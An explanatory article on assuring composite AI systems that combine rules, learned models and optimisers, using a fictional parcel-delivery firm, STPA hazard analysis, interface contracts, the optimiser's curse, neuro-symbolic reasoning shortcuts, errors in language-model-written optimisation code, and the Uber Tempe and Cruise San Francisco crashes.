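# Assuring AI systems that combine rules, learned models and optimisers

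## What combining AI techniques means, and why it complicates assurance

A composite system combines two or more AI techniques. For example, a bank may score loan applications with a model trained on past repayments and then apply written lending rules to the score. A hospital may forecast admissions and feed the forecast to a program that draws up the staff rota. A component is a part of the system that uses a single technique to turn inputs into outputs, and an interface is the point where one component's output becomes another's input. Assuring a composite system means gathering evidence and using it to argue that the system is acceptable for a stated use.

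Engineers combine techniques because one technique rarely suits every part of a practical problem. In *Graph-Based Orchestration of Heterogeneous AI Models*, Youngblood, Dvořák and colleagues (2026) argue that training a single model to do a whole job is rarely computationally feasible, since the job may include planning, dispatching, monitoring and recovering from failures. Scarce data is another reason. In the advisory firm Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024), the analysts Erick Brethenoux and Pieter den Hamer point to organisations that have few historical records but much human expertise, which they can write down as rules.

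The running example is a parcel-delivery system at a fictional firm, with fictional figures and mishaps. The firm runs vans from one depot, and four components of the system produce each morning's routes.

| Component (invented) | Type | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Learned | The customer's free-text delivery note | Fields, such as earliest delivery time and door code |
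| Travel-time model | Learned | Two addresses, the weekday and the hour | Forecast minutes between them |
| Rule set | Rule-based | Driver records, customer promises and the fields | Limits on shifts and delivery times, and a pass or fail for each finished route |
| Route optimiser | Optimiser | Stops, forecast minutes and limits | A route for each van |

### Three kinds of component

A rule-based component consists of explicit conditions and consequences. In the parcel system, one rule rejects any route whose planned shift is longer than nine hours. Such a component always gives the same output for the same input, and a depot manager or a lawyer can read its rules. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) contrast older expert systems, which exposed their reasoning as rules open to inspection, with language models, whose written-out reasoning can misrepresent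 the process that produced the answer.

People check rules by reading them and, where the stakes justify it, proving things about them. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes how far proof can go. If the rules need only propositional logic (true-or-false statements combined using "and", "or" and "not"), a truth table shows whether a conclusion always follows. The table has 2ⁿ rows for n statements, so twenty statements need about a million rows. First-order logic adds "for every" and "there exists", and no algorithm can decide the validity of every argument in it, though tools succeed on many individual ones. Even a complete proof doesn't show that the premises are true. The survey gives the example of a valid argument that all dogs are birds, because all dogs are animals and all animals are birds. Rules typically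 go wrong because they operate correctly on a false fact or because nobody wrote a rule for the case at hand.

A learned component, such as a language model, gets its behaviour from a training procedure that fits it to data. Training can capture patterns that nobody could write down, such as how rain on a Friday slows one ring road, and neural networks usually cope with some noise in their inputs. But testers learn little from reading the fitted numbers, so they use statistics. In k-fold cross-validation, for example, they divide the data into k parts, train on all but one, measure the error on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. For a travel-time model, the error might be the mean squared error over n journeys, (1/n) Σ (predicted − actual)². Testers also change the inputs slightly to see whether the output jumps, and for some networks they can prove a bound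 on how far it can move.

None of this guarantees that any single prediction is correct. A learned component tends to fail by returning a plausible wrong answer with no error message, and its test figures become less reliable evidence of its performance once the incoming data stops resembling the test data.

An optimiser searches for the option with the best score under stated constraints. The term includes solvers as well as planners, which are programs that find a sequence of actions leading to a goal. An optimiser can cover far more combinations than a human dispatcher can. For example, one van with ten stops can visit them in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders.

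A tester can easily check whether an optimiser's route is feasible by comparing it with each constraint. Checking that it is optimal is harder, because the tester has to know that no other permitted route is better. Solvers often provide a bound on how far a route could be from the best. If a solver proves that no permitted route takes less than 400 minutes and has found one that takes 412, that route is at most 3% longer than the best. Youngblood and colleagues also allow for designs that don't guarantee optimality but quickly return an answer reasonably close to the optimum. Some failures are visible, such as when the optimiser finds no permitted option or runs out of time. However, it may also return the best possible answer to a badly stated problem, and that answer would pass both the feasibility and optimality checks.

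### What people call these systems

The terms for these systems overlap but are not interchangeable. Gartner's "composite AI" is the broadest, and means combining different AI techniques, typically machine learning with rule-based reasoning, graph analysis or optimisation. "Neuro-symbolic AI" combines neural networks with symbolic methods such as logic rules and knowledge graphs (stores of linked facts), and Gartner classes it as one form of composite AI. Renkhoff and colleagues also describe the neuro-symbolic combination as a hybrid system, and "hybrid AI" is a looser term for much the same systems.

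The term "compound AI system" comes from work on language models. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) traces it to a post from Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, and *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) credits Zaharia and colleagues (2024) with identifying the shift from single models to systems of several components. Chen and colleagues write a compound system as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C the set of other components and D the design that connects them, so a compound system must include a language model. If the parcel firm dropped its language model and had staff type in the fields, the system would still be composite but no longer compound. A chatbot that pairs a language model with a learned document retriever is compound, although both parts are learned. Paul and Nandy's 150 failure reports come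 largely from software built around language models, so the proportions they found may not hold for a system of rules and a solver.

Gartner's entry on composite AI, from June 2024, lists five concerns among the obstacles to adoption:

- security
- ethical model behaviour
- observability, or how far people can reconstruct a system's internal workings from what it records
- model autonomy, the range of decisions a component may put into effect without approval
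- change management, the procedure for proposing, testing, releasing and reversing changes

Gartner says organisations must deal with these across the combined techniques. The entry makes the point in one sentence and offers no data, so it is more a practitioner's checklist than a finding. Gartner nonetheless rated the approach as early mainstream, with 20% to 50% of its target audience already using it. By contrast, SAT Live's *Call for Papers* for a 2025 workshop on composite AI described the development of such systems as "still a bit immature and mostly ad-hoc". Four of the five organisers had ties to Filuta AI, which sells tools for building composite systems and so has some interest in the view that current practice needs them.

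### How the parts fit together

Youngblood and colleagues, who work at the same company, describe any two models in a composition as nested, sequential or concurrent. When models are nested, one sits wholly inside the other, and the subsystem that runs the outer model can invoke the inner one. The parcel optimiser does this if it calls the travel-time model each time it evaluates a candidate leg. In a sequence, the earlier model finishes before the later one starts, as when the language model processes all the notes before routing begins. Concurrent models run at the same time and can interfere with each other. For example, two route optimisers with different search methods could exchange their best solutions so far.

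How the techniques are combined affects what a tester can inspect. When they run in sequence, the tester can check what one passes to the next. A nested model may run thousands of times within one search, on combinations of inputs that nobody chose for the test set. When models run concurrently, the result can depend on which one finishes first, so a rerun on identical data may give a different route.

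Running techniques in sequence can also rule out the best overall solution. In a food-delivery example from Youngblood and colleagues, a routing solver first assigns orders to drivers, and a planner then solves the wider problem using those assignments. If the planner cannot revise them, the combined result may not be the best possible, even when each step finds the best solution to its own part.

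A "control node" in this framework is rule-driven logic that connects the models and sits before, between or after them. Its settings determine whether it passes on all, some or none of the data, how it combines, selects and transforms its inputs, how it configures the next model, and which upstream results it needs before processing continues. The node should never halt processing permanently. The interfaces therefore contain rule-based components that also need checking.

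Youngblood and colleagues describe sending the same prompt to several language models and passing on only the content on which they roughly agree, to filter out fabricated answers. This doesn't catch errors that the models share. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running the same model showed a strong tendency to fail together. Youngblood and colleagues propose using models from different developers, which may weaken that tendency, but they report no measurement of it.

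The worked example is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one rod to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A control node converts the position into logical statements for a planner and a list of numbers for a learned model trained on past games. The planner and the model run in parallel. The planner supplies valid moves, the model scores them, and the node picks the valid move with the highest score. If scoring fails, the node uses the planner's first suggestion. The planner is therefore the fallback, meaning the simpler behaviour that takes over when a component gives no usable answer.

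This limits the learned model to choosing among legal moves, so a bad score cannot produce an illegal one. Bad scores can still keep the system from solving the puzzle. If the planner's candidates included every legal move and the learned model always gave the top score to moving the smallest disc, the system would move that disc between rods for ever. The fallback would never start, because scoring would not have failed. Legality also depends on the conversion step. If the node records a disc on the wrong rod, the planner will return moves that are valid for the recorded position but not necessarily for the real one.

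Youngblood and colleagues do not publish measurements comparing the design with a simpler one, and Filuta AI sells a platform that implements the framework. The case supports their vocabulary more than any claim about performance.

### Where the evidence stops

In an invented example, the travel-time model forecasts six hours of driving for a van and the stops need 2 hours 45 minutes, so the planned shift is 8 hours 45 minutes. The route satisfies the nine-hour rule, and the optimiser has proved that no shorter one exists. The driving then takes 10% longer than forecast, and the driver finishes after 9 hours 21 minutes.

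Each component can still show good evidence, but the three pieces of evidence are of different kinds. The travel-time model's average error may be well within its target, but that is an average over journeys like those in the test data. The rule provably rejects every planned shift above nine hours, but this limits the driver's actual hours only if the planned hours are right. The optimiser's route was the shortest for the forecast times it received, whether or not those times were accurate. Combining this evidence requires knowing how far the forecast can be wrong before the driver could exceed nine hours despite the rule. On this route the margin is 15 minutes in 360, or about 4%, and none of the component tests would have produced that number.

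Pan and colleagues give an example in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No individual component appears to have failed. Paul and Nandy found silent degradation, in which outputs get worse while every component still reports a healthy status, in 51% of their incidents, though their sample is small and drawn disproportionately from two software frameworks.

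In a 2024 survey, Renkhoff and colleagues were more hopeful about combination. Composite systems have an advantage over a lone network because a rule-based part can check or replace the network's output, and engineers can sometimes derive a readable decision tree from the network and verify the tree instead. But the survey found existing methods only partly sufficient even for the separate parts, and they did not work for some designs. In AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's game-playing program, a tree search chooses moves with the help of a network that evaluates positions. Validating the search in full would mean evaluating every move in every possible position. Testing the network would require positions with trusted labels, but no human had beaten the program, so if a label and the network disagreed, nobody could tell which was wrong. Renkhoff and colleagues concluded that no current test framework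 was suitable for AlphaGo Zero.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified two conditions for component tests to count as evidence about the whole system. A component's behaviour under test must reliably predict its behaviour in the full system, and the system's behaviour must follow from the parts and their specified interactions. Both conditions are less likely to hold when the parts are AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals over many steps with tools and memory, because each agent's input is then whatever another agent generates. Individually valid outputs can also contradict each other. In one of the paper's fictional scenarios, separate agents produce supply, strike and intelligence plans that are each sound but assume different timelines.

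Richard and colleagues leave narrow rule-based systems and classical machine learning out of their scope, and the parcel system is a milder case than those they consider. Its travel-time interface carries a number of minutes, so a tester can feed the optimiser any value in advance and record the result. The language model's interface is closer to the agent case. Its fields have a fixed format, but their content depends on what a customer typed. If a customer writes "not before 3", meaning 3 p.m., and the model turns it into 03:00, the field passes every format check and the van may arrive at nine in the morning. A contract, which is a written specification of a component's assumed inputs and guaranteed outputs, could require delivery times to fall within working hours. That would catch this error, but not a wrong time within those hours.

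## Mapping the components, their contracts and their hazards

A team can look for errors like the misread delivery time before the system goes live. The team lists the components, draws a diagram showing which components use each other's outputs, writes a contract for each interface, and then looks for hazards in how the components interact. The order matters because an interface missing from the diagram won't get a contract, and a contract that nobody can complete is often the first sign of a hazard.

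### Listing the components and drawing the map

The list of components should include everything that changes data on its way to a decision, whether or not anyone calls it AI. In the invented parcel system, the team starts with the four components that produce the routes, then finds an address matcher that turns typed addresses into points on a road map. It also adds the dispatcher, who can override a route, and the drivers, whose logged journeys become training data for the travel-time model.

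| From (invented) | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Rule set | Delivery times and other fields from customers' notes |
| Address matcher | Travel-time model | A map point for each stop |
| Travel-time model | Route optimiser | Forecast minutes for each leg |
| Rule set | Route optimiser | Limits on shifts and delivery times |
| Route optimiser | Rule set | Finished routes, with the planned length of each shift |
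| Rule set | Dispatcher and drivers | Approved routes |
| Drivers' logs | Travel-time model | Actual minutes, for retraining |

The map shows that the nine-hour rule is not an independent check on the optimiser, because both rely on the same forecast. The map also contains a loop. Drivers log only the journeys the optimiser sends them on, so changing the optimiser gradually changes the data behind the forecasts.

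### Writing the contracts

Programmers usually specify the data type of each output, such as a whole number for the forecast. A forecast in the wrong unit or an outdated one could still have the right type, so the contract must also state requirements such as the unit and the maximum age of the forecast.

| Term | Travel-time forecast (invented) |
|---|---|
| Assumed inputs | Two map points inside the delivery area, a weekday, and a departure hour from 06:00 to 20:00 |
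| Units | Whole minutes |
| Meaning | Driving time from kerb to kerb, including the search for a parking space but not the handover |
| Valid range | 1 to 180 for a single leg |
| Calibration | A middle estimate, which half of journeys exceed, and a high estimate, which one in ten exceeds, both for each leg and for a whole route |
| Age | Traffic data at most 24 hours old; each forecast carries the time of its creation and expires after three hours |
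| No usable answer | The marker "unknown" with a reason, such as an unmatched address; never zero or a blank |
| Receiver's response | The optimiser substitutes a slow estimate from road distance and flags the route; the dispatcher reviews any route with more than two such legs |

The line on meaning is needed because two teams can define the same quantity differently. Suppose the van from the earlier example makes 33 stops of five minutes each. If the forecasting team thinks parking is part of the stop and the routing team thinks it is part of the drive, neither team includes it. At one minute per stop, parking adds 33 minutes to a shift with 15 to spare, so the van finishes 18 minutes late even though both components pass their own tests.

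Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A high estimate is calibrated if one journey in ten exceeds it. The firm should check this separately for each district and time of day, since errors in one can cancel errors in another. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, argue that when a model's predictions are very uncertain, engineers must define tolerances for that uncertainty and align them with the other components. In their example of automatic emergency braking, the model of the surroundings would include a confidence level for each object's position and motion, and possibly another for whether the system has identified the object correctly.

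The parcel contract requires a high estimate for the whole route because the nine-hour rule applies to a whole shift, and the team cannot get that figure by adding up the high estimates for each leg. If delays on different legs are unrelated, the legs will rarely all run late on the same day, and the sum of 34 high estimates will be far too high. If rain slows every leg at once, the sum will be about right. A travel-time model that returns one number per leg cannot meet this contract, and the team learns this before building anything on the model.

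The last two lines of the contract belong together. If zero stands in for a missing forecast, an optimiser that minimises driving time will favour that leg because it appears to take no time. An explicit "unknown" prevents this only if the receiving component has a defined response to it.

Developers can rarely guarantee that a learned component will give a correct answer, but they can describe its errors. For a component that detects pedestrians, Bencomo, Cabot and colleagues (2024) suggest a confusion matrix, which counts how often each true class receives each label, together with a distribution of the errors in location. For the parcel firm's language model, the matrix would separate delivery times that the model read correctly from those it left blank and those it misread. Two models with the same accuracy can carry different risks, because staff can fill in a blank field after reading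 the customer's note, but a misread time looks the same as a correct one.

### Reasoning from the contracts to the whole

Assume-guarantee reasoning combines the contracts. Each has the form "if assumption A holds for the input, then guarantee G holds for the output". If every component's guarantee implies the assumption of the component that receives its output, the system's final guarantee holds whenever the external inputs meet the first assumptions. A team can check these links without running the system. For example, the misread 03:00 satisfies a guarantee that the output is a valid clock time, but not an assumption that the input falls within working hours.

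The logic is exact only if every contract always holds, and learned components usually offer a rate instead. Suppose that each of four components keeps its contract in 99% of cases, so that each breaks it once in 100 cases. If all four breaches fall in the same case, every contract holds in the other 99. If no two coincide, every contract holds in only 96. More generally, for n components with breach rates ε₁ to εₙ, the share P of cases in which all the contracts hold satisfies

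1 − (ε₁ + … + εₙ) ≤ P ≤ 1 − max εᵢ

If the breaches are independent, P is 0.99⁴, or 96.06%, which is close to the worst case. The parcel firm's breaches are probably not independent, because a flood could both lengthen journeys and fill the delivery notes with unusual instructions. Such clustering raises the share of good cases but concentrates the bad ones on the same day. To guarantee 99% for the whole system without knowing how the breaches coincide, the firm would need 99.75% from each of the four components.

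The rates must also refer to the same cases. A travel-time model that meets its contract on 99% of legs may meet it on every leg of a smaller share of routes. For routes with 34 legs, that share is between 66% and 99%, and about 71% if the breaches are independent.

Even a careful calculation fails if the components receive different inputs in operation than they did in testing. In an invented example, the travel-time model meets its contract on 99.5% of town journeys and 75% of rural ones. Only 2% of the test journeys are rural, so its overall rate in testing is 99%. In operation, the optimiser tries combinations of stops that no dispatcher would have considered, and 20% of its requests to the model are for rural legs, which lowers the model's overall rate to 94.6%. With the other three components still at 99%, the range for the whole system falls from 96–99% to 91.6–94.6%, although the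 model has not changed and its test report is accurate.

More data from the same source would not fix this, since the test set has to contain what the upstream components send. More broadly, Bencomo and colleagues argue that learned components often work as black boxes, which they call "the opposite of composable abstractions", so safety methods that build up from parts to the whole do not apply to them directly. Tests on simulated inputs can also miss problems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for grasping space debris, for which engineers had written 20 requirements. Some requirements appeared satisfied in simulation, but tests on a physical testbed revealed gaps in them.

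### Looking for hazards in the interactions

A contract covers only what its writers thought of, so a system can do harm even when every contract holds. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the harm and works back to the interactions that could lead to it. It treats safety as a problem of control, in which an accident happens because a controller, human or technical, gave an unsafe instruction or failed to give a necessary one. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out four steps.

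The analysts begin by identifying the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, and by setting the boundary of the system. A presentation on the website of INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under some worst-case environmental conditions. For the parcel firm, one loss is a crash involving an exhausted driver, and the hazard is a driver still at work after nine hours. The system includes the dispatcher and the drivers but not other traffic.

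Next they draw the control structure, which adds control and feedback to the map of interfaces. Each controller sends control actions to a process, receives feedback about it, and keeps a process model, a stored picture of the process's state. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose landing legs vibrate as they deploy. The vibration triggers a touchdown signal, the process model wrongly records the craft as on the ground, and the controller switches off the thrusters in mid-air. This can happen without any component failing. In the parcel system, the rule set controls the working day by approving routes, and its process model is the planned shift length. It receives no feedback after approval, because the drivers' logs go only to retraining.

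The third step goes through each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways, which apply to the approval of a route as follows:

- **Not given when needed:** the rule set approves no route, and urgent medicines stay at the depot.
- **Given when unsafe:** the rule set approves a route whose actual shift will run past nine hours.
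- **Given too early or too late:** approval comes an hour late, and the van meets heavier traffic than the forecast assumed.
- **Stopped too soon or applied too long:** approval remains in force after a road closure has made the route too long.

The fourth step is to look for loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might occur. For example, a route that will overrun might be approved because the traffic data was out of date, an unmatched address produced a leg of zero minutes, or neither team counted parking time. Or the forecast may have been accurate until the dispatcher added two collections after the van had left.

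The analysts then turn the scenarios into requirements. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to control policies learned by trial and error, counts this as a fifth step. One requirement could be that the rule set tests the high estimate of driving time instead of the middle one. If the high estimate for the earlier route is 396 minutes, the shift comes to 561 minutes with the stops. That is 21 minutes too long, so the rule rejects the route and the van carries fewer parcels. Driving takes longer than the high estimate about one day in ten, so a route planned right up to the limit would still overrun that often. Another requirement could be that vans report their progress at midday, so that the dispatcher can remove stops from any that are running late. A tester can check this by simulating a day with driving times 10% above forecast and seeing whether the reports warn the dispatcher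 in time.

### How this compares with analysing each component

In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), an older method, the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces the consequences. In the parcel system, this would quickly find a crashed server or an optimiser that runs out of time. It would also find the low forecast if the analyst counted inaccuracy as a failure. It is less likely to find the uncounted parking, because both components meet their own specifications, or the missing feedback from the vans, because an absent connection belongs to no component. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues more generally that analysts cannot understand failures in a complex system by splitting it into components, because some properties arise only from how the components interact.

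That is a reason to use STPA alongside component analysis rather than in place of it, because component failures such as server crashes still happen. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), which concerns an AI-supported safety system for hydrogen leaks, also presents STPA as a complement to traditional techniques.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* describes a pilot at Google that provides the best figure for the method's value. Two engineers working part-time for five months identified defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This judgement was made after the fact and concerns service reliability, and the paper does not compare the results with what the same engineers would have found using FMEA.

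The work in STPA grows quickly. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios, or four unsafe variants of each action and four scenarios for each variant. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes the process as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly to help new practitioners who may get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. A small team can start with its worst losses and stop when the remaining ones no longer justify the effort. Because STPA is a worst-case method, it explains how harm would come about but does not give probabilities, so the team still needs the contract arithmetic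 to get a rate.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. Over the next 4.4 seconds, the software repeatedly switched her label between vehicle, bicycle and "other" (an unknown object), but never labelled her a pedestrian.

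Fixed rules turned each label into a predicted path. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. As the woman walked towards the car's path, the software therefore alternated between predicting that she would stay still and predicting that she would move along the adjacent lane.

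At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an imminent collision that the car could no longer prevent within its programmed braking limit of 7 m/s². Another rule then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this rule because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres, and relied on the human operator to intervene. After that second, the software sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown, because its design did not allow hard braking just to make a crash less severe. The car struck her at 39 mph.

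The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, but it misclassified the woman, so at least one component gave a wrong output. The rules then made the misclassification much more dangerous. When the lidar (a laser-based distance sensor) detected her 5.2 seconds before impact, the software had no tracking history and could not determine her speed, so it predicted a stationary object. In contract terms, the receiver treated an unknown speed as zero. In STPA terms, the car did not brake when a person was moving into its path, because its process model lost her movement each time the software changed her label.

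Uber later changed these rules. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber also phased out the suppression of braking and let the car brake hard to reduce the force of a crash. These changes would help even if the labels remained unstable, and the NTSB concluded that some of the changes made after the crash could have directly affected the outcome.

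In a comment on a system-safety mailing list, *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, PBL argued that hazard identification would surely have exposed the unsuitable object categories. That is easier to claim after a crash, but Uber's operators had occasionally met people crossing mid-block and their training covered jaywalkers, so the basic hazard was already known. Factors other than the interfaces also contributed. The operator was streaming a television show, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference.

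### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped briefly, then moved off, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) filed an investigation report with the state regulator that included a root-cause analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident.

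After a collision, the car's software worked out the point of impact from tracking data recorded just beforehand. The pedestrian was lying in the road, largely hidden from the lidar sensors, with only a raised leg in view. The software wrongly placed her at the side of the car and registered a side impact. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the response to a side impact was to pull over in the outermost lane. Although the car was already in that lane, the digital map had the lane's edge mislabelled, so the software did not treat the position as a stopping place and drove on, reaching 7.7 mph. The car stopped for good only after a mismatch between the wheel speeds triggered a separate fault response.

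The pedestrian's label had been unstable here too, but Exponent found that this did not affect what the car did after the collision. Cruise had designed the response to treat every object other than a vehicle as a person, so an uncertain label had a safe default. An uncertain position could also have had one if the tracking component had signalled that its estimate was unreliable and the receiving rule had then treated the impact as frontal. A contract therefore needs to specify both the "unknown" signal and the response to it.

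The technical account depends heavily on Cruise. Exponent worked from the company's data, and the public version of its analysis has many redactions. Koopman (2024) analysed the crash from outside the company but drew on the same report. Cruise also wrote the description of the defect in a record kept by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. According to that description, the collision-detection subsystem could make a car try to pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

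In STPA terms, the unsafe control action is pulling over while a person is under the car or in contact with it. An obvious requirement is that the car stay still after any collision until someone has established that moving it would endanger nobody. But a car that stops in a busy lane after a light scrape is also a hazard, and Cruise had built the pull-over to get cars out of live traffic. An STPA analysis would list both hazards, but the engineers would need other evidence to judge how often each would arise.

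## Testing how errors pass from learned components into rules and optimisers

An analyst can identify a bad forecast as a possible cause of an overlong shift without knowing how often it will cause one. The frequency depends on how the optimiser and the rules use the forecast, and they can turn a small error into a bad decision. Testers therefore have to trace errors from one component to the next, including errors that don't make any component fail its own tests.

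### How an optimiser selects errors

In an invented example, the parcel firm can choose between ten routes that each take 30 minutes. The travel-time model's forecasts are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 3 minutes. The optimiser picks the route with the shortest forecast. The lowest of ten errors averages about 1.54 standard deviations below zero, so the chosen route's forecast averages 30 − 1.54 × 3, or about 25.4 minutes, although the drive still takes 30. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. A tester who averages the model's errors over all ten routes will find no bias, because the bias appears only in the forecasts the optimiser selects.

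Suppose a rule requires the route to take at most 28 minutes. All ten routes should fail. A route picked in advance has a 25% chance of a forecast low enough to pass. The route with the lowest forecast fails only if all ten forecasts are above 28 minutes, which happens 5.4% of the time (0.7475¹⁰), so the rule wrongly passes it 94.6% of the time.

Switching to the high estimate from the firm's contract, which here is 3.8 minutes above the forecast, helps less than one would expect. The drive exceeds this estimate 10% of the time when the route is picked in advance, as the contract specifies, but 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰) when the route is chosen for having the lowest of ten forecasts.

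The effect grows with the number of options. With 100 equal routes, the winning forecast would average about 22.5 minutes. The effect shrinks when the forecasts share their errors, since rain that slows every route equally doesn't make any one of them look better. If the errors have correlation ρ, the average shortfall is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it to 2.3 minutes. Real differences between routes also reduce the shortfall, because the route with the shortest forecast is then often one that is truly faster.

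Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each forecast towards what the firm would have expected without it. If the true times of similar routes have mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the forecast errors have standard deviation σ, the corrected version of a forecast f is

μ + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (f − μ)

With μ = 30 and τ = σ = 3, a forecast of 25.4 minutes becomes 27.7. In the example the routes don't differ, so τ is zero, every corrected forecast is 30 and the rule rejects all ten. The correction depends on good values for μ and τ, so the firm should also compare forecasts with actual times on the chosen routes alone.

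### Right answers from wrong concepts

Comparing forecasts with outcomes works when the outcome reveals the error, but some errors leave the outcome correct. This can happen when engineers train a network through a set of rules. The network labels what is in an image, the rules turn the labels into an answer, and training corrects the network only when the answer is wrong. The network can therefore learn wrong labels that still lead to the right answers. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato et al., 2023) analyses these "reasoning shortcuts".

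Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, retell an example from that paper. A car must stop for red lights and for pedestrians, and its network learns to label pedestrians as red lights. The mistake becomes dangerous when engineers reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, which may drive through red lights but must stop for pedestrians.

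| Scene | Network's label | Ordinary car | Emergency vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light only | Red light | Stops, correctly | Drives on, correctly |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stops, correctly | Drives on, wrongly |
| Clear road | Nothing | Drives on, correctly | Drives on, correctly |

In their other example, a network reads three images of handwritten digits, and its only training signal is that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can label every image 0, because 0 + 0 = 0. Giving the network the true totals removes that solution, but others may remain. If 3s appear only alongside 5s, the network could read both as 4 and still get 8. A pair of 3s with a total of 6 would rule this out, provided the network gives both 3s the same label. The rule alone doesn't determine what the labels mean, so the training data must contain combinations that rule out the wrong labels.

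The most direct remedy is to train the network on correct labels for the concepts as well as on final answers, but people have to supply those labels. Pretrained models can supply concepts with less effort, though Marra and colleagues warn that they may bring their own mismatches. Extra rules exclude some wrong interpretations but may not leave only the right one. Users can also correct individual labels if they understand the concepts. A tester can check a sample of the labels against human judgement, then apply a different rule to the same labels, as in the emergency vehicle example.

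Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, plotted a network's intermediate labels and found that it had learned a shortcut. In their Pathfinder task, the network predicted which pixels contained dots and which neighbouring pixels were connected, and a program used these labels to classify the image. The network had learned to predict much the same circuit for every image and to switch a single dot on or off to produce the answer. Its accuracy was about 73%, almost the same as an ordinary network's, so accuracy alone did not reveal the shortcut.

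### Code that runs but states the wrong problem

When a language model writes an optimisation problem, the problem can also contain an error and still give the right answer in some cases. In an invented example, planners at the parcel firm describe each day's work in plain English, and a language model turns it into code for a solver. Van A costs £1 per parcel, van B costs £1.50, and each can carry 120 parcels. The language model leaves out van A's limit. On a day with 100 parcels, the solver correctly puts them all in van A, for £100. On a day with 150, the best plan puts 30 parcels in van B and costs £165, but the solver puts all 150 in van A for £150 and reports that solution as optimal.

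*SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes semantic errors, where the code returns an answer but doesn't represent the intended problem, from syntactic errors, where the code crashes or the solver declares it infeasible. On IndustryOR, a set of industrial problems, three rounds of self-review by the language model fixed 66.7% of the syntactic errors but only 21.4% of the semantic ones. Unlike a crash, a wrong formulation produces a normal-looking result, with no error message to work from.

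Measurements of the gap between running code and correct code vary widely. *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap, on problems built by combining several requirements. Up to 91.1% of the programs returned a solution that the solver accepted as feasible, but only 0.5% were correct. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gap for 11 recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Of 6,171 programs, 4,602 reported an optimal solution, and 338 of those (7.3%) had the wrong objective value. For five models fine-tuned on optimisation, the figure was 166 of 458 (36%).

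The 7.3% understates the problem, because a program can reach the right value with the wrong constraints, as the faulty van code did on the quiet day. In one case from *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025), a language model reached the best possible objective value even though it had identified only half the required constraints correctly. *ORGEval* (2025) argues that a formulation should be correct for all possible data, so one matching answer is not enough.

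Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, compared the formulations themselves. They gave 3,034 problems to generators of six sizes, each of which produced both written mathematics and code, and then used a logic solver to look for a decision that one version allowed and the other prohibited. The two versions matched in 43.2% of cases, and they both matched and gave the correct answer in 25.2%. Automatic repair raised these figures to 88.2% and 40.2%. After repair, the mathematics and the code therefore agreed but the answer was wrong in 48% of cases, so a firm shouldn't take agreement between them as evidence that either reflects the planner's request.

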